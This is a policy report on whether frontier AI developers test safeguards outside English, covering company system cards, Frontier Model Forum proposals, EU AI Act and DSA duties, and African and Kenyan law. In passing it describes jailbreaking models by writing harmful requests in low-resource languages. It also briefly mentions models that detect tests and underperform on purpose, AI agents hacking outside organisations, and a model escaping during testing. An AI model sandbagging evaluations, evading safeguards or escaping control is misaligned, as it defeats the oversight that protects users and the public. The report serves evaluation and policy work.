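The scores on the earlier page came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge that translators had put into 14 languages. Its questions are complete sentences in standard language, with the right answer always among the options. A worried caller to a health line probably won't speak that way or offer answers to choose from. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that most multilingual benchmarks are translations of older English ones, so a model trained on the English questions may score well on the translations for that reason. MMLU tests knowledge, so a score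 of 99% isn't evidence that the model refuses harmful requests.

Anthropic's published safety tests cover fewer languages than its capability scores. According to *Section 8*, a third-party summary of the appendix to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company sent the model harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, and found minimal differences between the languages. That agrees with the outside tests in which recent leading models refused about as reliably in other widely used languages as in English. But all seven languages have far more digital text than Hausa or Igala. Spanish, Indonesian, Bengali and Swahili have capability scores on Anthropic's language page but are not among the seven. Anthropic may have added languages to its safety tests since the card's publication on 7 April.

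In the same results, an average hides a weakness. Mythos Preview responded harmlessly to 97.84% of the harmful requests, only 1.4 percentage points below the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, but it failed on more than a quarter of the requests about illegal and controlled substances. Outsiders know this because the company published a separate result for that category. They could spot a similar failure in one language only if the company published a result for that language.

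According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic says these safeguards are why it can offer Fable to all users, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. The case for releasing Fable so widely therefore depends on the safeguards working in every language users might try.

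### How the two companies compare

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Languages in capability tests | At least 13 besides English, with a score for each (Fable 5.2) | 12 in IndQA, which is separate from the system cards |
| Languages in safety tests | Seven (Mythos Preview, April 2026) | Not named in the descriptions of the main harmful-request tests (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Attention to a particular country | Brazilian Portuguese as a distinct variety | IndQA, for India |
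| Availability | All Claude users (Fable 5.2) | 208 places for the ChatGPT app, 188 for the API |

That set of Anthropic results gives refusal rates for only seven languages, so it has no rate for the main language of many countries. The results of OpenAI's main tests don't give refusal rates for individual languages. OpenAI could be running safety tests in more languages than Anthropic without publishing them, and Google's practice could differ from both.

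### The industry body's account of the gap

The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, is more direct about English-only testing. In its July 2026 brief, the Forum says that safety training rarely happens outside English and, where it does, covers only a handful of languages with plenty of text. It also says that tests for advanced cyber risks and for CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) risks are especially concentrated in English. This is fairly strong evidence, because an industry body has little reason to exaggerate a weakness in its members' work. However, the brief doesn't break the gap down by company.

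English may be good enough for some of these tests. In September, Anthropic reported results for version 5.1 of Fable and Mythos on cyber tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym. A flaw in a program is the same whatever language the attacker speaks, so repeating such tests in several languages might add little. Testing safeguards in several languages is more useful, because attackers can write in whichever language gets the best results. The Forum also points out that some technical knowledge exists mainly in non-English sources, so a test in English may underestimate what the model can provide.

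For CBRN and cyber risks, the Forum wants tests to measure uplift, which is how much the model adds to what a user could do without it. Uplift probably varies by language. Someone who reads only a low-resource language can find much less through a web search, so the same answer could help them more than it would help an English speaker. The Forum therefore calls for a separate baseline in each language, including what a web search in that language finds.

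*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of Anthropic's latest system card, quotes the results of an exercise in which 16 participants worked on a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and 16 on one about rare earths. Thirteen of the first group and 14 of the second thought the task would have been impossible within 16 hours without the model. Repeating this exercise in Swahili would be expensive, because a company would need participants and graders who know the science and are fluent in Swahili. The Forum describes such people as scarce.

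The Forum suggests testing combinations of language, cultural context, and the user's fluency or expertise, because a model that passes a language test may still fail when a conversation relies on local idioms or authority figures. Even ten languages, two cultural settings and two levels of fluency would require 40 versions of each prompt.

### Three tiers of languages

Since no company can test 7,000 languages in depth, the Frontier Model Forum proposes three tiers. High-priority languages would get full coverage, and a second group would get basic coverage. Low-resource languages would get "a minimum safety floor" and some targeted research funding. The Forum doesn't assign particular languages to the tiers, define the floor or set a score that a model must reach.

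The main language of the example country would almost certainly be in the lowest tier. The criteria for the top tier include number of speakers, presence of people likely to misuse the model, variety of language families and scripts, and availability of resources. The last criterion could keep a language in a low tier, because a language with little test data would be less likely to get full coverage, and companies would then have less reason to collect more data.

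The Forum makes an exception for jailbreaks, which it wants companies to test for in a wider range of languages because an attacker can use any language, even one with few ordinary users. An attacker in London could translate a request into Igala, for instance, so companies have a reason to test Igala even if few of their customers speak it. The exception would do little for ordinary callers to the health line, who need correct advice.

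Shared public benchmarks don't yet fill the gap. According to the Forum, AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers 12 areas of harm in English, Chinese and French as of July 2026. MLCommons plans to add Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese, which would bring the total to eight languages, none of them from sub-Saharan Africa. The Forum also says that many such efforts concentrate on harms such as toxicity, hate speech and child safety, and have little multilingual coverage of cyber or CBRN risks.

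### The New Delhi commitments

Accounts differ on how much developers promised in the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which they signed around the time of the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Bhatia and colleagues describe a clear requirement that providers conduct multilingual evaluations. The Frontier Model Forum says the signatories recognised that models need to work better across languages, and that neglected languages and cultures need tests of their own. On this softer reading, a company could keep its promise by agreeing that the tests are needed.

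Neither account mentions a deadline, a minimum number of languages or a penalty. The commitments are nonbinding, so a signatory that did nothing might be embarrassed at the next summit but would not be fined.

There is little clear evidence so far that the commitments have been met. *Section 8* lists three changes that Anthropic made to its standard safety tests for the April card. The company added a category for illegal and controlled substances, split self-harm and eating disorders into separate tests, and merged two categories of child sexual abuse. None of these changes concerns languages, though two months was not much time to add any that did, and the overall scope was the same as for previous models. In its July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic includes multilingual work among the capabilities it tested, and it has since published language scores for Fable 5.2. But it published similar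 scores for older models, so the new ones don't show that the commitments changed anything. Also in July, the Forum still described multilingual coverage as limited.

### What critics want and how companies could reply

Bhatia and colleagues worry that the commitments will become a box-checking exercise. They cite a Microsoft Research survey that found many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark. A company could run that benchmark, report the score and truthfully claim to have tested the language.

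They want local experts and speakers to help design the tests and run them. Their example is Samiksha, a set of tests that Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project developed with community health workers in India, called Accredited Social Health Activists. The health workers knew which terms people use for their symptoms and how long they like answers to be. A translator working from an English test would probably miss these details.

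Bhatia and colleagues also want evaluators who are independent of the companies. Some companies give outside researchers special access to their models but choose who gets it. Bhatia and colleagues would add legal protection for good-faith researchers whom the company didn't choose. They accept that companies will keep running their own tests and deciding which problems to fix first, but want the detailed results published at regular intervals.

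One reasonable reply from companies is that a provider can't test for uses it doesn't know about, such as the future health line, and that the phone company is better placed to test the finished service. This is partly right, and Bhatia and colleagues also want tests that fit the setting where people will use the system. But a provider can predict that people will ask medical questions in every country it serves. It could test common ones in the main languages before launch and leave details such as clinic opening hours to the deployer.

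Companies could also argue that publication is dangerous, and they have good reasons to keep weapons prompts private. The Frontier Model Forum notes that CBRN and cyber test questions can contain details useful to an attacker, and that each additional translator or annotation platform is another place from which they could leak. Export control laws may also restrict who can handle the material. These concerns don't apply to questions about tuberculosis treatment, and they don't justify withholding the results of any test. The Forum itself recommends reporting results by language, type of harm and method of attack, along with how often the graders disagreed, instead of as a single overall score.

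A harder objection is that a table of failure rates by language would show attackers which language to use. This risk is real but probably small, because attackers can find weak languages on their own with little effort. Faruna found apparent weaknesses in four West African languages with 14 prompts in each. A company that still considered the table too risky to publish could give it in confidence to regulators in the countries concerned.

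## What EU law requires before a model is placed on the market

The tests that companies publish at launch are largely voluntary, but the EU AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce certain large-scale risks. Companies that sign the Code of Practice commit to doing so before launch. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's requirements for these models since 2 August 2026.

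Neither the Act's main article on these models nor the Code's safety chapter expressly requires testing in any of the EU's 24 official languages. A lawyer could argue that more general wording implies such a duty, but the argument is fairly good only for jailbreaks and is weak for bad advice. Two other sets of EU rules refer to local conditions, but one won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and the other covers only very large online services.

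### The duties in Article 55

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through products built on the model. The *Article 55* page from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, gives the article's text and the Act's definitions.

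The provider of such a model has four duties. It must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and reduce systemic risks "at Union level", which suggests one assessment for the whole EU rather than 27 national ones. It must report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. It must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattacks.

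These duties already apply to models launched since August 2025. Providers of older models generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A firm that builds on an older model today may therefore depend on a provider that doesn't yet have to meet them.

Article 55 gives little detail on how to comply, and the Code of Practice provides it. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties under Article 55 but must convince the Commission that it meets them in some other way.

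### From notification to launch

Under the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), a company first writes a framework that explains how it will assess systemic risks and which levels of risk it will accept. It must finalise the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before launch.

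Under Measure 1.2, the company must then complete a full risk assessment before it places the model on the market. It identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again. It can reuse any parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate.

Every company must consider four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
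- people losing control of the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

The company also draws up its own list of other possible risks, using examples such as public mental health, discrimination and threats to democratic processes. It then decides which of these are systemic, so it could consider bad medical advice in a small language and rule it out as not systemic.

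For each remaining risk, the company gathers background information, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate". The company compares this estimate with its own criteria, adds a safety margin, and may launch only if it judges the risk acceptable.

Commitment 7 requires the company to explain all this to the AI Office in a Model Report. The report must cover why the risks are acceptable and what would make that conclusion out of date. It must also describe the versions of the model on sale, the company's assumptions about how people will use the model, and how the company ran and scored each relevant test, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each.

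The five samples may be too few to show which languages the company used, though the AI Office can ask for more. If one prompt in ten were in a language other than English, all five would be in English about 59% of the time.

The company must give the AI Office the report by the time of launch, or up to 15 business days later if the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and has received an interim version. The company doesn't need the Office to approve the report before launching. The public gets at most a summary, and Article 55 requires that information obtained by authorities be kept confidential, which also limits how far a regulator outside the EU could use it.

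### How good the tests must be

Appendix 3 of the chapter sets the standard for tests in the full assessment. A test's result must be accurate in the test setting (internal validity) and a reasonable guide to how the model behaves elsewhere (external validity). Other researchers must also be able to reproduce the test.

The company must work hard to bring out what the model can do, which the chapter calls elicitation. A model may seem harmless in a test because the testers wrote poor prompts or gave it too little computing time, or because it detected the test and underperformed on purpose. The company must also test its safeguards, including how well they resist jailbreaks.

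Testers need technical skill and knowledge of the risk. Signs of this include a PhD, three years of relevant work, or having designed a widely used test. These examples don't include fluency in a language or knowledge of a country. Testers also need enough computing power and, where appropriate, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods, including time to design or adapt the tests as well as run them. This is guidance rather than a fixed minimum. Four weeks might be enough for a team that already has good prompts in the right languages, but it would be tight for one that had to commission translations, have native speakers check them, and find graders who know both virology and Estonian.

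### Outside evaluators and the two exceptions

Under Appendix 3.5, a company must also have qualified outside evaluators test the model, with two exceptions. The evaluators can't depend on the company financially or operationally, and they must be free to reach their own conclusions.

The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the company can treat as a safe reference. The reference model must either have been through the full process or have been on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025. The new model must not raise materially different risk scenarios or score more than negligibly higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks. It must also have no known differences, including in its safeguards, that would foreseeably make the risk materially worse.

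A cheaper version of a flagship model would often qualify for the exception, since it usually scores lower. This makes sense for bioweapons, because a less capable model gives an attacker less help. It makes less sense for languages, because small models had some of the largest gaps between languages in outside tests. A known weakness in the cheaper model's safeguards could rule out the exception, but a company that has never tested the model in Maltese doesn't know how well its safeguards work in that language.

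The second exception applies when a company can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The shortage of people who know both weapons science and a smaller language has little effect on this exception, because the qualifications concern the risk and the testing method, and an evaluator who works only in English can meet them.

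The rules for outside testing after launch may be more useful to a small country. Companies must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions of their models, unless the "similarly safe" exception applies. They can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. A university in Malta could apply for access to test a model in Maltese, but the company would choose among the applicants, using criteria it has to publish.

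### The missing languages

No commitment, measure or appendix in the Safety and Security chapter mentions a language, a region or a Member State as something to test. Member States come up only in a recital on whistleblower law. The chapter does refer to other test conditions, namely images and other formats, computing power, tools and the software around the model.

*Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (Artūrs Kanepajs, Vladimir Ivanov and Richard Moulange, 2024) tested five advanced models in all 24 official EU languages to see whether they were easier to jailbreak in languages with less digital text. It recommended mandatory assessments of models' abilities and weaknesses across languages, research on public opinion, and state support for multilingual AI. These proposals are still relevant, although the models tested are now out of date.

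The Code's drafters didn't adopt the first recommendation, but they came closer to the second by letting companies use surveys and community consultations to gather background information on a risk. These methods are only optional examples, and none has to cover a particular language. State support is a matter for public budgets rather than for a code that companies sign.

### Whether more general wording creates a duty

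Four phrases in the chapter could support a duty to test in more languages.

The first is "external validity". An English test is a poor guide to how a safeguard works in Maltese, so a company that relies on English alone seems to fall short. But Samwald and colleagues say a company may show external validity by documenting the test conditions, how varied they are and how they differ from the real world. A company could do much of that by stating that it tested only in English. The phrase therefore supports a duty to disclose that other languages weren't tested more strongly than a duty to test them.

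A small country could still benefit after launch, because a company must update its Model Report if new developments materially undermine the external validity of its tests. If researchers published good evidence that a model helps with weapons when asked in Latvian, the company would probably have to reassess the risk and report to the AI Office.

A second possible basis is the requirement that a company's tests match the "expected use context". A provider that advertises support for a language expects people to use the model in that language. But the examples given are technical, such as giving the model the same tools in the test as in a product. The phrase is also part of the rule on elicitation, whose purpose is to find out the most a model can do. Models are usually most capable in English, so an English test will often serve that purpose.

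The argument from misuse is better. A company's testers must be at least as good at eliciting dangerous behaviour as the attackers it worries about, and any attacker can translate a request with a free online tool. The company must also use state-of-the-art methods to check whether people can bypass its safeguards. The chapter defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, beyond ordinary best practice.

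The Frontier Model Forum's July 2026 brief makes it hard for a company to argue that jailbreak tests in many languages are too advanced to expect. The Forum's four founders have all signed the Code, and the Forum wants such tests in a wider range of languages. But this argument offers little protection to any one country. A company could test in Swahili and Igala, find that its safeguards hold, and reasonably say that it had covered this type of attack without testing in Maltese. The tests would also cover only systemic risks, such as weapons and cyberattacks.

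Finally, the chapter lists unreliable performance, discriminatory bias and the vulnerability of the "specific environment potentially affected by the model" as possible sources of systemic risk. A country whose news comes from a few small outlets in one language may be more exposed to a manipulation campaign than a large country. A company has to consider such sources when it identifies risks, but it can do so in a written analysis, without testing the model in the country's language.

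### Whether harm in a small language is systemic

The main counter-argument is that these duties concern systemic risk, and harm within a small language group may not count as systemic. Malta has about half a million people, roughly 0.1% of the EU's population. Many mix Maltese with English, as city dwellers do in the example country. Suppose a Maltese phone company launches the same kind of health line and it gives some callers dangerous advice.

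This could be a serious failure without being a systemic risk. The advice is bad because the model is weak in Maltese, but a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. It would also be hard to show a significant impact on the EU market. Samwald and colleagues treat both conditions as essential, along with the ability to spread at scale.

The same fault may affect many small languages at once, but this increases the number of people affected only a little. Maltese, Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian and Slovene together have fewer than ten million speakers, around 2% of the EU's population. The total would be higher with languages such as Arabic and Turkish, which millions of EU residents speak but which aren't official EU languages. Even then, the health line's fault would not come from an advanced capability.

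Under the definition, a significant impact can come from harm to public health or fundamental rights as well as from a model's reach. A model with few users can therefore still have a significant impact, but the harm must be significant for the EU market as a whole.

The counter-argument is much weaker for jailbreaks. If a request in Maltese gets a model to help with a biological weapon, the weapon could kill people anywhere, however few people speak Maltese. Elections are somewhere in between. A campaign in Estonian would reach few people by EU standards, but the Code's definition of harmful manipulation mentions damage to democratic processes, and Estonia's government votes on EU decisions. A company that ignored such campaigns because Estonia is small would be taking a legal risk.

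For ordinary bad advice, I think the counter-argument probably succeeds.

 A duty to test the health line in Maltese would have to come from rules on the finished product.

### High-risk systems and their setting

The AI Act sets requirements that high-risk AI systems must meet before they are placed on the market. High-risk systems include those for certain uses in hiring, education and essential services. A system that sorts emergency patients by urgency would be high-risk, while one that gives general health advice might not be.

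Under Article 10(4), the data used to train and test a high-risk system must take into account the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of its intended use (European Commission, *Article 10*, wording as of 27 July 2026). The duty applies only "to the extent required by the intended purpose", but a triage line for Malta would have trouble meeting it with tests in English alone. The system would need to handle local place names and services, and callers who switch languages.

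Under Article 42(1), a system trained and tested on data that reflect its setting is presumed to comply with Article 10(4), according to the European Commission's *Article 42* page. This may not help a firm that builds on a frontier model, because the firm can test with Maltese calls but didn't choose the data the provider used to train the model.

These duties fall on the provider of the system, here the phone company or its supplier. The model's provider has a smaller role. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, Article 25(4) requires a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help it will give. The phone company could use that agreement to ask for the model's failure rates in Maltese, if the model's provider has measured them.

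The Act's high-risk rules, which come closest to requiring market-specific evaluation, do not apply yet. EU legislators postponed them in the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports.

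### ChatGPT and the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. Article 34 applies to services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated. They must assess systemic risks such as the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public health or children. The assessment must take account of regional and linguistic aspects, including those specific to one Member State. Services must carry it out every year, and also before they introduce a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

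This is the clearest reference to language in any of the EU rules discussed here, and it now matters for ChatGPT, which the Commission designated as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot in the DSA's strictest tier, according to *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (Schumacher, 2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, so the first assessment isn't due yet.

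It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the assessment must cover. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the designation rests on the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Many conversations don't involve a web search. OpenAI must also assess "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for including the chat function under this term. However, the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging service.

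If the designation covers the chat function, OpenAI would have to consider whether ChatGPT gives wrong voting information in Slovene or handles a suicidal teenager badly in Latvian. If it covers only search, OpenAI would still have to consider the voting question when ChatGPT looks up the answer online. Either way, the designation covers ChatGPT itself but not the Maltese phone company's health line, even if that runs on an OpenAI model.

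Designation also requires independent audits and data access for researchers. Vetted researchers can request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks, and others can use data that is publicly accessible in ChatGPT's interface. A Slovene research group could use these rights to check OpenAI's account of the risks ChatGPT poses in Slovene.

Other chatbots may come under the DSA as part of a larger service. In January 2026, the Commission opened a formal investigation into X, already a designated platform, over its Grok chatbot after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform. Article 34 does not apply to a chatbot that is neither designated nor part of a designated service, even if it works poorly in a given language.

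### The AI Office's powers and how it has used them

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, request access to a model to test it, and require safeguards. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. However, the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* page describes technical discussions with companies as the "first tool of choice", with formal powers for when discussion isn't enough.

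The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reports more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia.

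Accounts differ on how many of these requests concerned safety. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the requests to more than 30 companies were about copyright, and that selected developers received separate requests about safety and security. The safety questions covered protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators, how companies follow up on evaluators' advice, and monitoring after release. Language coverage isn't among the reported topics, though it could come up under the question about outside evaluators.

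The Commission took a sharper tone after several incidents in which AI agents hacked outside organisations. On 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over such incidents. The AI Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

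Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing, before launch. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, but the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Under the narrower reading, the AI Office would have less power over what a company does before launch, including which tests it runs.

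The AI Office's reported uses of its new powers so far have been requests for information, not fines or recalls. Under current law, it could also request access to a model and test it in Maltese or Estonian itself. But its capacity is limited. Before the powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. It can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, whose work includes model testing.

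Firms that build on someone else's model can report alleged infringements by its provider through a dedicated channel, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Maltese phone company could use this channel if the model behind its health line kept failing in Maltese. But the company would need to identify a rule the provider had broken, and poor performance in one language probably isn't enough.

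## What the African Union and national AI laws outside the EU require

Outside the EU, a provider's duties before launch depend on each country's law, and few African countries have turned their AI plans into law. The African Union (AU) has had a continental AI strategy since 2024, but it creates no duties for companies. Kenya's Senate has a bill that would require risk assessments before some AI systems go into use, but a committee has recommended that the Senate not proceed with it. South Korea and Vietnam have had AI laws in force since early 2026, and both laws cover foreign companies. Neither these laws nor Kenya's bill expressly requires a provider to test a model in the local language.

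### The African Union's strategy as a legal text

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) is official AU policy. The AU's Executive Council, which represents the 55 member states, adopted it at its session in Accra on 18 and 19 July 2024.

The African Union's Continental AI Strategy is neither a law nor a treaty. It sets no penalties and depends on member states to carry it out. Its call for action addresses the AU Commission, member states, development partners and the private sector. It calls on companies to work with innovators, invest in AI, and help Africa build datasets, computing power and skills. The list doesn't include testing a model before offering it to Africans.

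The AU can also make treaties, but slowly. *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, an analysis by Akana and King'ori for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, gives the example of the Malabo Convention, which covers personal data, electronic commerce and cybersecurity. The AU adopted it in 2014, but it came into force only in 2023, when a fifteenth state ratified it. Such a treaty binds states rather than companies, so each state would still need its own law before it could demand anything from a provider.

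### What the strategy recommends on testing and safety

The AU considers independent review important for reducing harm from AI systems. It recommends impact assessments, particularly UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment, to find out how a system affects people in different societies, partly by consulting the communities concerned. In its section on gender and diversity, it recommends such assessments before and after a system's rollout. It also wants member states to have independent institutions that oversee the use of AI, enforce emerging standards, and give people a way to seek redress.

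The boldest proposal is a regional AI Ethics Board, independent of governments and companies. It would review applications from research groups seeking to develop new large-scale AI systems that could significantly affect African societies. A frontier model fits that description quite well. But the AU doesn't explain why a company in California would apply, or what would happen if the board rejected its application. Without national laws behind it, the board could do little more than criticize a company publicly.

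The strategy's section on AI safety is mostly about security. The AU describes a safe and secure system as one that malicious people can't get into and whose operators find and fix any breach quickly. A chatbot that gave a Hausa speaker dangerous medical advice could still meet that description. The section does list fraud, scams and impersonation among the threats, and it recommends a centre of excellence to analyse risks to political systems and critical infrastructure.

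The AU also discusses language, but mainly as a matter of culture and access. It warns that generative AI in English threatens Africa's linguistic diversity, and it wants support for AI that works in African languages. In its sections on languages and safety, it doesn't recommend checking that a model's safeguards work in those languages. A country could follow both sections and still end up with a chatbot that is fluent in Yoruba but refuses fewer harmful requests in Yoruba than in English.

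One suggestion is more relevant to the health line in the example country. The AU lists the approval of AI as a medical device among the gaps that governments may need to fill. If a country required such approval and counted the health line as a medical device, the phone company would need approval before opening it. But the requirement might not cover general health advice.

### What the timetable has delivered

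Implementation runs from 2025 to 2030. According to Akana and King'ori, the first phase covers 2025 and 2026, when the AU and its members are supposed to write national strategies, find money, and set up governance structures, advisory boards and centres of excellence. A review follows in 2027, and work on the core projects starts in 2028.

With the first phase almost over, the clearest progress is on national strategies. An OECD table based on information available in April 2026 lists 17 African countries that have adopted one, a little under a third of the AU's members. Six of the 17 strategies are dated 2025 or 2026, but two of those are doubtful, because Zimbabwe also has an entry for 2023 and Lesotho also appears among the countries still working on a strategy. The dates don't show whether the AU's strategy influenced the new ones.

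There is less evidence about the rest of the plan. In May, an entry in the OECD's policy database, *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), still described an African AI readiness index as planned. Even completing the first phase on time would not have changed what a provider must do at launch, because that phase's goals were plans and institutions rather than rules for companies.

### Kenya's bill

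Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill is a good guide to what an African AI law might require, because its full wording is public. Senator Karen Nyamu sponsored the bill, which had its first reading on 2 April 2026. The Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026) summarises it, and the law firm Oraro has published the clauses with comments on each.

Kenya's AI bill would probably apply to foreign providers, because its definition of a provider doesn't depend on where the company is. A provider is anyone who builds or commissions an AI system and then, under their own name or trademark, places it on the market or puts it into use. But the bill doesn't define "placing on the market", has no clause on companies abroad, and doesn't require them to appoint a representative in Kenya. The proposed AI Commissioner could enter premises, summon people and demand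 records, but these powers work best on a company with an office in Kenya.

Clause 26 would require a provider or deployer of a high-risk system to carry out a risk assessment and a human rights impact assessment before deployment, and to act on the risks it found. The provider or deployer would also have to make the system robust and accurate, and keep records of training data, outputs and performance for at least five years. High-risk systems would include those used in healthcare, education, agriculture, finance and employment, so a health line like the one in the example country would probably be high-risk in Kenya, though it might not be in the EU.

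The duty would apply less clearly to the frontier model behind the health line, because a general-purpose model isn't tied to a sector such as healthcare and the bill has no separate rules for such models. So a provider could probably open its API in Kenya without an assessment, and the phone company would do the first one months later. The offence of skipping an assessment also applies to a person who "deploys" a high-risk system, so a provider that only sells access could argue that its customer deployed it.

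Few of these assessments would get an outside check. The Commissioner would have to review assessments of public-sector systems, but a private company would have to share its assessment only if the Commissioner asked for it or audited the system. Providers of high-risk systems would also submit annual compliance reports, and the public would see the parts that weren't confidential.

Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, classes the bill as containing testing requirements, but no clause requires testing in Swahili or any other Kenyan language. The closest is clause 36, which would let the government regulate "dataset diversity, and localization in artificial intelligence applications". Localization could mean adapting a system to Kenya, but in digital law it often means storing data inside the country. Clause 28 might be more useful, because it would require providers and deployers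 to tell users about a system's limitations. If a company knew its health line worked badly in Swahili, it would have trouble leaving that out, but it would have nothing to disclose if it had never checked.

Deploying a high-risk system without the risk assessment could bring a fine of up to five million shillings (about $39,000), two years in prison, or both. Company directors who knew about the offence and didn't exercise due diligence would be guilty too. In the text that Oraro published, the offences are in clause 35, but a drafting error applies the penalties to offences "under section 34", which deals with public bodies. A company facing prosecution would certainly raise the mistake, though a court might disregard it.

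### Why the Senate committee rejected the bill

*Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the Senate's committee on information and communication technology rejected the bill in October because it considered the penalties too harsh and the rules too heavy for a young industry. The committee feared that fines, criminal liability and continuing compliance duties would together push local developers out of the market. Ngugi considers this concern reasonable because much of Kenya's AI industry consists of start-ups with thin margins that adapt open-source tools for farming, lending, health and education. Ngugi also describes fines based on turnover and a separate AI Authority, but neither appears in Parliament's digest.

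By 4 December, the committee wanted AI legislation to wait for a national policy, according to Whitehead (2026) in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*. The committee's recommendation does not end the bill, which is at the second reading stage with no recorded vote, according to *The Artificial Intelligence Bill*, a page on the parliamentary monitoring site Mzalendo. For now, Kenya has no dedicated AI law. A court may also influence what happens, since the High Court issued an order in February on a petition about the lack of safeguards for high-risk AI, as iAfrica reported.

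The committee's objection is much stronger for local start-ups than for frontier providers. A $39,000 fine could close a small Kenyan company, but a frontier provider would hardly notice it. The bill imposed the same duties on both, and the start-up would often have done the assessment despite knowing less about the model than the company that trained it. Limiting the duties to the largest providers would answer most of the committee's concern, but a provider might respond by withdrawing from Kenya, which would hurt the start-ups that depend on its model.

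### Ethiopia, Morocco and Nigeria

Ethiopia has a draft AI law, according to technology law scholars Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u in allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026). Like Kenya's bill, it follows the EU in banning systems with unacceptable risks and setting requirements for less risky ones. Yilma and Mutung'u don't discuss whether it would apply to foreign providers or who would enforce it. The draft wasn't yet binding on companies in April, when 5A Law Firm's *AI, Personal Data Protection, And Corporate Liability In Ethiopia* (2026) named a data protection law and a national AI policy as the two main developments. The policy dates from June 2024 and sets directions on ethics and legal frameworks, according to the OECD database's *National Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). It guides the government and doesn't regulate providers directly.

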